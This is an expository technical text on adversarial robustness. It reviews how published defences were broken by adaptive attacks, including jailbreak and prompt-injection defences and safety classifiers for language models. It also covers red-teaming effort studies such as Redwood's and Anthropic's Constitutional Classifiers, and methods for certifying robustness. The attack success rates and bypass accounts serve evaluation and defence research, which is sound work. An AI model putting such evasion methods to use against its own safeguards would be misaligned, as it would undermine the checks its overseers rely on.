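Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without proving it. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven defenses completely and the other partially.

The other two defences used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the network to label them correctly. The stronger defence, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031 of the brightness range. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in it, and their attacks did not disprove its designers' claims.

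Researchers responded by testing more defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined from leading conferences, although almost all of these had already faced adaptive attacks of some kind.

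Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. One of the thirteen defences flagged an image if the classifier's scores for it changed a lot under random noise, because adversarial examples from standard attacks tend to behave that way. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4 per cent of them. Tramèr and colleagues searched for adversarial examples whose scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught none. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

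The same thing has since happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden output, and prompt injections, in which someone else hides instructions in material the model reads. The paper's attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve, whereas the original evaluations had found success rates near zero for most of them. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with a fixed set of attacks to 96 per cent with the paper's attacks. The original evaluations had mostly used lists of known attack prompts, or general-purpose attacks with small computing budgets.

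Four of the twelve defences were separate detectors, which are safety classifiers in the sense used here. The attacks got past three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent of the time. These rates may overstate what an outsider would achieve, because the attackers could see the detectors' confidence scores and outsiders often cannot. But human red-teamers also found hundreds of successful attacks on these detectors. Nasr and colleagues still consider such detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

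They also ran a red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of defences and tasks, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. With images, by contrast, gradient attacks find adversarial examples far better than any person could. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence for a language-model safeguard than for an image classifier.

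Athalye and colleagues covered every paper at one conference that met their criteria, so seven out of nine is the actual rate of masking in that group. Tramèr and colleagues, and Nasr and colleagues, instead picked defences to illustrate a range of techniques. They broke every one, but that does not give the failure rate for published defences in general, although Tramèr and colleagues did report on every defence they had initially selected. Still, when a new defence has faced only its designers' own attacks, there is good reason to expect that a determined outsider will attack it more successfully.

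Adversarial training is the main exception. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that only this method and its variants had held up over time, and Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, still rank it as the strongest of the defences that offer no proof. Public leaderboards track its progress, and the best known, RobustBench, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74 per cent on CIFAR-10, with practically the same limit on changes to each pixel as in the 2018 study, where the best figure was 47 per cent. Even with that classifier, an attacker can get a wrong label for roughly one image in four.

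A leaderboard score is also only an upper limit on robustness, and it depends on how well a standard set of attacks suits each classifier. For two of the defences that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, attacks from the AutoAttack collection greatly reduced the measured accuracy, but a test of the attacks themselves indicated that they were probably not the strongest possible.

### Planting a failure to test the attack

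One way to test an attack is to build an altered version of the classifier that certainly has an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. The altered classifier has to resemble the original closely, or success against it would be weak evidence that the attack works on the original. Most image classifiers have many layers that turn the image into a list of features, and a last layer that turns the features into scores. For each image, Zimmermann and colleagues keep the feature layers and replace only the last one.

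1. Draw random points from inside the norm ball around the image, usually 999 of them, and one more point from a corner of the ball. (With a limit on each pixel, the ball is a cube.)
2. Train a new last layer that gives the label 0 to the image and the inner points, and the label 1 to the corner point. Skip the image if no such layer separates them perfectly.
3. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the image, and record whether it finds any allowed input with the label 1.
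4. Run a random search with a similar number of tries and compare the two success rates.

The corner point is within the threat model and has a different label from the image, so an adversarial example exists by construction. An attack that often fails to find one is too weak to support a claim that the original classifier is robust. The random search measures how hard it is to find an adversarial example. If it does about as well as the attack, the example was too easy to find, and the test doesn't show that the attack is strong.

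Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the evaluations of thirteen published defences, using 512 images for each and requiring a success rate of at least 95 per cent. All thirteen evaluations had overestimated robustness, and the test flagged eleven of them. In one case, the original attack found the planted failure for only 4 per cent of the images. Inspection showed that the evaluation code had left part of the network free to change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted failure every time. When they ran the corrected attack on the real defence, the defence's accuracy fell from the published 60.15 per cent to 1 per cent or less.

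The two flawed evaluations that the planted-failure test missed had different faults. One used a sound attack but moved images away from the label the classifier gave instead of the correct label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected its mistake. The test cannot detect this error because the altered classifier labels all its starting images correctly. In the other evaluation, the planted failures were too easy to find, and random search found more than 75 per cent of them.

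Passing the test shows only that an attack can find one artificial kind of failure in a network with the same feature layers. The real failures may be harder to find, so Zimmermann and colleagues call a pass necessary but not sufficient. Kaur's proposal to try a red team on a model with a known weakness has the same limitation, since the measured success rate applies only to weaknesses like the planted one. A failed test removes the evidence that the classifier was robust, but it doesn't prove that the classifier is vulnerable. An attack that fails the test can still break a defence. Four of the thirteen stronger attacks that broke these defences scored below 95 per cent on the planted failures.

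### Can a tester be sure of finding a failure?

No sequence of queries can guarantee success on every classifier, since any strategy with too few queries can miss Srivastava's hidden failure sets. A guarantee needs further conditions, and *Contract And Conquer* gives some under which a black-box attack must find an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds.

The tester starts with an image that the target classifier labels correctly and collects the target's labels for about 300 images, including this one. The tester then trains a substitute network on these labels. Because the tester knows the substitute's parameters, they can use a gradient attack to search for an allowed change to the image that fools the substitute. The tester then submits the changed image to the target. If the target gives it the same wrong label as the substitute, the search ends. Otherwise, the tester adds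 the changed image to the training set, with the target's label, and trains the substitute again. The next search covers only the part of the norm ball close to the latest changed image, and this region shrinks with each round.

Chistyakova and Pautov prove that the procedure succeeds if three things hold:

- The substitute agrees with the target on every training point, and half the gap between its two highest scores is always more than some margin $m$.
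- None of the substitute's scores changes by more than $g$ times the distance moved, where distance means the largest change to any pixel.
- In every round, the gradient attack finds an input in the current region that fools the substitute.

If δ is the radius of the original norm ball and each step between candidates is at most $t$ times as long as the last, with $t$ below 1, the number of rounds $k$ needs to be no larger than the first whole number that satisfies

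$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(\delta g/m)}{\ln(1/t)}.$$

The experiments used δ = 0.125 and t = 0.99. If the margin were 0.1 and $g$ were 10, the limit would be 252 rounds.

The candidates get closer together until two successive ones are less than $m/g$ apart, which is too close for the substitute to give them different labels. The substitute mislabels the later candidate, because the attack on the substitute succeeded, so it must mislabel the earlier one too. The earlier candidate is in the substitute's training set, where the substitute gives the same label as the target. So the target must also have mislabelled the earlier candidate, and the tester already had an adversarial example.

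The theorem's guarantee depends mostly on the third condition. Suppose the target labels the whole norm ball correctly. Once the search region is small enough, a substitute that meets the first two conditions must also label that whole region correctly. The attack on the substitute then fails, so the third condition is not met and the theorem does not apply. The same thing can happen when the target has a failure elsewhere in the ball, because the search may have shrunk to a region that excludes it. The tester cannot tell from the failed search which case occurred, so the theorem does not guarantee finding a failure whenever one exists. Chistyakova and Pautov argue that a suitable choice of substitute can meet the conditions in practice, and they leave weakening the third condition to future work.

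The experiments are a weak test of the guarantee. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the method fooled a standard ResNet-50 network every time with a budget of 500 queries, but so did three older attacks that have no guarantee. The best of the older attacks did need larger changes to the pictures, by about 18 per cent on average, measured by the most altered pixel. The networks had no special defence, so adversarial examples were probably plentiful. The initial training set also used about 300 of the 500 queries, which would leave too few for the 252 rounds in the example above if each round took one query.

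### Effort as a measure of security

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plentiful computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, and did not try to measure how hard it was to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day lacks the kind of security that cryptography provides. But someone deciding whether to use a safeguard may care a great deal whether breaking it takes a minute's work or a month's. Testers can also measure this effort even when no one can show that the safeguard has no failures.

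Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made such a measurement in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022). The researchers trained a classifier to filter the output of a program that continued short stories. It had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Over several rounds, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier accepted as safe, and the researchers added these to the training data. One round used automatic paraphrases of passages that had already fooled the classifier. For another, the researchers built a tool that highlighted the most influential words in a passage and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score.

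The table gives the average time that contractors needed to find one failure, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Ordinary test data could not have revealed this difference. On 100,033 randomly drawn passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries, and an intermediate version missed three. All three missed so few because they were very strict, each blocking about a quarter of harmless passages. Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of under 0.1 per cent, yet a contractor could find a new failure in less than an hour.

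Adversarial training roughly doubled the attackers' work, but better tools offset most of that increase. A contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes against the final classifier, compared with 20 minutes for a contractor without it against the original. A measurement of attack effort therefore depends on the attackers' tools and goes out of date when those tools improve.

The answer also depends on who is attacking and what counts as a failure. The contractors' successes against the final classifier tended to be milder or more ambiguous, with injuries that the text only implied. When Ziegler and colleagues used the same tool themselves, they found clearer failures, partly because they had different ideas about where to look. They had trained the classifier on the same general type of attack that they used to measure it, so the doubling may not extend to other methods. Their results do suggest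 that the training introduced no new weaknesses, since passages that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions.

Anthropic has since used hours of red-teaming as evidence for safeguards on its commercial models. For its 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, it invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimated the total effort from usage logs at 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and no one got more than six answers with about the same detail as an unguarded model.

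One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but Anthropic traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which had let some text through after the classifier flagged it. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the problem, because the classifier had made the right decision.

The prototype that withstood this red-teaming also refused far too many harmless requests for general use. Anthropic then built an improved version that raised refusals in real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It tested that version mainly with automated evaluations, in which the system refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts held back from training, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. The hours of human red-teaming therefore tested a different classifier from the one with the low refusal rate.

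Later testers had more success. Anthropic opened a public demonstration in February 2025, and within about a week four entrants had passed all eight levels of its challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Outside experts also succeeded where participants in the bounty programme had failed with their 569,000 queries.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation FAR.AI red-teamed versions of the January 2026 successor system, for which Cunningham and colleagues reported the 1,700 hours. Ranking the two systems by hours would be a mistake because the attackers, the questions and the standards for success differed. A system is also not weaker just because no one has attacked it for long.

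Redwood could calculate an average time per failure because its contractors found many failures. A campaign that finds none gives only a minimum time for the people who took part. Even a well-measured time can fall sharply after the first success, because a universal jailbreak may take months to find but minutes to copy.

The newer Anthropic system also uses probes on the model's internal activations. Probes take little compute to run and can score well on benchmarks, but a benchmark score doesn't measure how much effort an attack would take. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, tested a leading probe for recognising high-stakes conversations. They had an ordinary language model write test cases and revise them based on the results, without access to the probe's parameters or gradients. This modest effort uncovered recurring patterns of false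 positives and false negatives. They tested a different probe from Anthropic's, so the result doesn't show how Anthropic's system would fare.

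## Can robustness be proved instead of tested?

A failed attack gives an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, while a certificate contributes to the lower bound because it covers the whole norm ball. For the linear spam filter, the certificate was a one-line distance calculation. Certifying a neural network takes more work, and researchers mostly use one of two approaches. With bound propagation, a program follows the whole ball through the network and calculates how low the score for the correct label can fall. With randomised smoothing, the developer replaces the network with a vote among its predictions on many noisy copies of the input, and a theorem gives a radius within which the outcome of the vote cannot change.

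### Following a whole ball through a network

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Here is a very small network of this kind, with two inputs:

$$s = 0.3-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

Suppose that a positive score $s$ means the correct label. The original input is (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.3, and the attacker may change each number by up to 0.1, so both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The simplest form of bound propagation keeps an interval for every quantity in the network:

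1. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does $x_2-x_1$.
2. Each ReLU therefore lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The score is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1.

Since −0.1 is negative, the calculation cannot rule out a wrong label. But no input scores −0.1, because $x_1$ would have to exceed $x_2$ by 0.2 while $x_2$ also exceeded $x_1$ by 0.2. The interval calculation treats the two ReLUs as independent, although both depend on the same two inputs. Their sum is $|x_1-x_2|$, which is at most 0.2, so the true minimum is 0.1 and the label is safe.

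A method like this is sound, meaning it never certifies a ball that contains a failure, but incomplete, meaning it sometimes fails to certify a ball that contains none. A negative bound is therefore not evidence of an adversarial example.

Splitting the ball into two cases completes the proof. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the second ReLU is zero and the first is at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0.1. If $x_1\le x_2$, the first ReLU is zero and the second is at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0.1 everywhere in the ball.

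Verifiers automate this with a procedure called branch and bound. The program computes a bound, and if the bound doesn't settle the question, it picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign, splits the problem into one case for each sign, and bounds each case. It closes a case when the bound is positive. If it finds an input with a negative score, it stops and reports an adversarial example. Once a case fixes the sign of every ReLU's input, the network is a linear function on that part of the ball, and standard methods find its exact minimum. Given enough time, the procedure always reaches an answer, which makes it complete as well as sound.

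Better bounds reduce the number of splits needed. For $z$ between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line $(z+0.2)/2$. If we replace both ReLUs in the example with their lines, using $z=x_1-x_2$ in one and $-z$ in the other, $z$ cancels and the lines add up to 0.2. This shows that the score is at least 0.1 without any splits. Lines give a better bound than intervals here because they preserve how each quantity depends on the inputs.

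Straight-line bounds are not always tight enough to prove robustness. Over the same range of $z$, the score $0.12-\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-0.1)$ has a true minimum of 0.02, but the best bound from straight lines is −0.03. Splitting the range at $z=0$ and bounding each part separately gives the true minimum. These errors add up over many layers, so a bound that works for a small network can be useless for a deep one.

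### Why an exact answer can take so long

If the inputs to $k$ ReLUs could each be positive or negative, there may be up to $2^k$ cases to check, which is more than a billion when $k$ is 30.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether some allowed input violates a given property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so a fast method that works for every network is unlikely to exist. NP-complete problems are among the hardest of those whose solutions can be checked quickly. An adversarial example can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but finding one or showing that none exists can be hard.

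To see why, take a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. It has a number of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to make every clause true at once. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that encodes such puzzles as networks with one hidden layer. A simplified version of the encoding goes like this:

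- Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
- The clause "a or not b or c" becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-(1-b)-c)$. For inputs of 0 or 1, this equals 1 if all three parts of the clause are false and 0 otherwise.
- Each variable $x$ also contributes $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$, which is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive everywhere in between.

The score is the sum of all these terms. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only at an input that solves the puzzle. Proving that the score stays above zero for every allowed input therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could quickly decide whether any 3-SAT puzzle has a solution, and most computer scientists believe that no such program exists.

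NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and trained networks are often much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tried their verifier on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their method treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and fixes the violations as it runs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to image networks, notes that in many cases the program does not have to consider a ReLU's active and inactive states separately. The original ACAS Xu runs still took between seconds and days, and some did not finish. In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds each.

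The difficulty of proving robustness also depends on how a network is written down. One set of problems in the competition comes from a tool that rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs can receive inputs of either sign, without changing what the network computes. The two best programs still solved all 120 of these problems, but most of the others solved fewer than 80 per cent.

### What current verifiers can handle

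According to Goodfellow and Papernot, the first verifier of this kind, from 2010, had been shown to work only on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. The VNN-COMP competition has measured progress every year since 2020. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 questions in 24 sets, and thirteen programs took part. Each question specified a network, a set of inputs, a property to prove and a time limit of 20 seconds to roughly 20 minutes. The organisers ran every program on a rented machine with at most one graphics processor.

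The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound, and adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds. It answered 3,164 questions, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on five sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
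| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | about 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Almost a third of the questions behind the overall 94 per cent concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The winner answered all of those, and without them its share is 91 per cent. But the shares in the table are probably lower than they would be for randomly chosen images, because the designers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer problems had removed images that simple bounds could already certify.

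Size alone does not predict how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are the second smallest networks in the table but have the most undecided questions, because transformers use operations that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to bound. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its 18 questions allow the attacker to change only a single pixel, so its perfect result does not show that verifiers can handle realistic attacks on networks of that size.

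The competition also gives some idea of how much splitting adds to the number of proofs. One entry, SuperSimple, runs a standard attack, then tries straight-line bounds, and gives up without splitting if neither settles the question. It produced 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Part of the difference arises because the easy images, which such a program would have solved, were removed.

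A proof by software is only as reliable as the software. On the vision transformer problems, a program called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. These problems are unlikely to expose a false proof, because the designers had filtered out most images with known adversarial examples. Elsewhere in the competition, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner also had one such answer, on problems with deliberately hidden failures. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues aim to require each program to output, along with its verdict, a proof that others can check.

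### A vote over noisy copies

In 2019, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and only one certified defence, randomized smoothing, worked on full-size ImageNet images. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how much robustness this defence can guarantee. Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network by certifying a different classifier.

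Let $f$ be any classifier, which they call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give when someone adds random noise to the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ is Gaussian, with an independent draw of standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then $g$ gives the same label to every input within a Euclidean distance

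$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The theorem holds for every $f$, whatever its size or design.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies "cat" and 10 per cent "dog". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The radius rises to 1.16 if the split is 99 per cent "cat" and 1 per cent "dog".

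The proof considers the worst base classifier that fits these numbers. When an attacker moves the input by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The old cloud and the new one overlap, so the labels that $f$ gives in the old cloud limit what it can do in the new one. The attacker would do best if the 10 per cent of "dog" labels sat where the move increases the density of copies most. For Gaussian noise, those are the points furthest along in the direction of the move. The worst base classifier is therefore a linear one, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (This step is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.) For this classifier, the share of "cat" labels after the move is

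$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a move of 0.4 lowers the share of "cat" labels from 90 to about 68 per cent, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50, equal to the share for "dog". Any other base classifier with the same starting shares keeps at least as many "cat" labels after the same move, so "cat" still wins the vote for every move shorter than 0.64.

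We can check the formula on the spam filter. Smoothing does not change a linear classifier with two labels, because the noise is as likely to push a message one way as the other. Message A is 2 units from the boundary, which is four standard deviations if σ = 0.5. So $p_A$ is Φ(4), and the formula gives 0.5 × 4 = 2, the exact distance.

For other classifiers, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues show that no larger radius can be guaranteed knowing only $p_A$ and $p_B$ about $f$, but they also construct a case in which the smoothed classifier never changes its label and the formula still gives only a tiny radius.

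The certificate covers only the vote over noisy copies of the image. The base network may well have an adversarial example right next to the original image, but such examples cannot change the vote if they make up a small enough share of the noisy copies. This is why random noise can be used to prove robustness even though it is a poor way to find adversarial examples.

The method requires a base classifier that works on very noisy images. An ordinary network isn't trained on such images and often mislabels them, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same level of noise.

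### What sampling costs

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples. They first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then classify 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower limit on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. If the limit is above one half, they assign all the remaining probability to the runner-up, which reduces the formula to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ with the lower limit in place of $p_A$. Otherwise, the procedure abstains.

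The number of samples caps the radius even if every copy gets the same label. After n unanimous votes, the lower limit on $p_A$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, where α is the accepted chance of error. This is the earlier formula for n clean tests, with α = 0.001 in place of 0.05. For σ = 0.5, this limit gives the following caps on the radius.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on $p_A$ | Largest radius that can be certified |
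|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Using a million copies instead of 100,000 takes ten times as much computation and adds about a quarter of a unit to the radius. More noise raises the cap, but it also causes the base classifier to make more mistakes. With 100,000 copies, certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, with an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

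Because the procedure relies on random samples, it can also certify a radius that is too large. The probability of such a false certificate is at most α, or one in a thousand, for each image. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that allows up to ten false certificates on average. This risk does not grow with the attacker's skill, but repeating the procedure on the same image and keeping the largest radius would increase it.

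The classifier also has to estimate the vote when it is in use, usually from far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues let it abstain when the leading label is not clearly ahead, so that it returns a label different from $g$'s at most one time in a thousand. It abstained on 12 per cent of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies per image, and on 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker who moves an image almost to the edge of the certified radius may be able to bring the vote close enough to a tie to force an abstention, without causing a wrong label.

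### How much accuracy can be certified

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate for the whole ball. The next table compares it with clean accuracy, the share labelled correctly without an attack. The 2019 figures are for randomised smoothing. The 2026 figures, from Ladner and colleagues' report, are for networks trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN checked these networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. In the column of allowed changes, "distance" is Euclidean, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and "per pixel" is the largest change allowed to any pixel value.

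| Year and images | Allowed change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, CIFAR-10 | distance 0.25 | 77% | 61% | – |
| 2019, CIFAR-10 | distance 0.5 | 66% | 43% | – |
| 2019, CIFAR-10 | distance 1.0 | 66% | 22% | – |
| 2019, ImageNet | distance 0.5 | 67% | 49% | – |
| 2019, ImageNet | distance 1.0 | 57% | 37% | – |
| 2019, ImageNet | distance 3.0 | 44% | 12% | – |
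| 2026, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per pixel | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2026, CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 per pixel | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 2026, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 2026, TinyImageNet | 1/255 per pixel | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

A distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value from black to white, or a thousand pixel values by 8 steps out of 255 each. On CIFAR-10, a ball of radius 0.5 contains every change of up to about 2.3/255 per pixel value, so the 43 per cent from 2019 can be compared with the 66 per cent from 2026.

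Accuracy in both columns is well below what uncertified defences appear to reach. With practically the same limit of 8/255 per pixel, the adversarially trained network from 2024 kept about 74 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, while the best certified figure in the 2026 report is 35.49 per cent.

The certified network's true robustness is close to what has been proved, so loose bounds do not explain this gap. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.34 per cent of the images (the undecided column) and settled the rest. If its answers are right, the network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.49 and 36.83 per cent. The network mislabels about 43 per cent of the images without any attack, and another 20 per cent or so have adversarial examples.

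So most of the gap comes from differences between the networks. To make a network verifiable, developers train it to keep the computed bounds tight, which pushes it towards simpler functions that fit the images less well. Cohen and colleagues quote the developers of an earlier certified defence, who acknowledged this effect and whose training had set many of the network's weights to exactly zero. The adversarially trained network doesn't have that constraint and is more accurate, but its 74 per cent is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy.

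At 2/255 the bounds matter more. The first network's robust accuracy lies between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent and the wider one's between 60.28 and 74.61, so the wider network may be more robust even though its certified accuracy is nearly six points lower. Choosing between them by certified accuracy would partly mean choosing the network that is easier to analyse.

Smoothing has a different trade-off, controlled by σ. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 67 per cent with σ = 0.25, but 100,000 copies were not enough to certify any radius of 1.0 or more. Certifying a radius of 3.0 required σ = 1, and clean accuracy fell to 44 per cent because the noise hid so much of the picture.

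### Smoothing in high dimensions

The ImageNet radii cover only small changes per pixel if the attacker may change every pixel. A full-size picture has 150,528 pixel values, so changing each by the same amount gives a Euclidean length about 388 times that amount, since 388 is roughly the square root of 150,528. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers such changes only up to 0.5/388, which is about a third of one brightness step out of 255. A radius of 3.0 covers about two steps.

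*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar et al., 2020) proves that better noise will not solve this if the noise is drawn independently from the same distribution for each pixel. The result covers distance measures indexed by p, where p = 2 is Euclidean distance and p = ∞ is the largest change to any pixel. For p above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as $1/d^{\,1/2-1/p}$, where d is the number of dimensions. For p = ∞ this rate is $1/\sqrt d$, so quadrupling the number of pixels halves the upper limit on the radius. No noise of this kind does substantially better than Gaussian noise in this respect.

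Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, reached a similar conclusion from the other side, without the assumption that the pixels' noise is independent. They asked how much noise is necessary to certify a given radius ε for every possible base classifier. With the largest-change measure, the variance of the noise must be at least proportional to

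$$\frac{d\,\varepsilon^2(1-\delta)}{\delta^2}$$

for 99 per cent of the pixels, where δ is here the gap between the scores of the top two labels. The typical noise on a pixel thus has to grow with $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. For a full-size ImageNet picture and ε = 8/255, that product is about 12 times the whole range from black to white. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so the number indicates only the scale, but noise of that order would leave nothing of the picture to classify.

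For Gaussian noise of a fixed strength σ, the limit on the certified Euclidean radius is about the same in any dimension d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that the radius shrinks as d grows, citing a bound that contains the factor $5/\sqrt d$. But the bound multiplies this factor by the typical length of the noise, which is about $\sigma\sqrt d$ for Gaussian noise, so the square roots cancel and leave a limit of roughly 5σ. The radius would shrink only if larger pictures required weaker noise. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger pictures tolerate stronger noise, because a picture of 224 by 224 pixels remains recognisable under noise that ruins the same picture at 56 by 56.

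The limits for the largest-change measure apply only to certificates that use nothing about the base classifier except its votes. A method that also uses the weights could in principle certify more. Bound propagation does use them, and it certifies 35 per cent of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. A Euclidean certificate would need a radius of about 1.74 to cover all of those changes, and the 2019 smoothed classifiers certified at most 14 per cent of images at the smaller radius of 1.5.

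## What does a proof of robustness leave uncovered?

The certificates for image classifiers cover norm balls, and their value for security depends on how well a ball matches what attackers do. A ball can be too small to include every change an attacker could make. It can also be so large that it includes images whose correct label differs from the original's, and the certificate then guarantees that the classifier mislabels them.

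### When the true label changes inside the ball

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) turns a "3" from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into a "5" by changing 20 pixels. A classifier certified to answer "3" for this image after any change of 20 pixels must still answer "3", which is now wrong.

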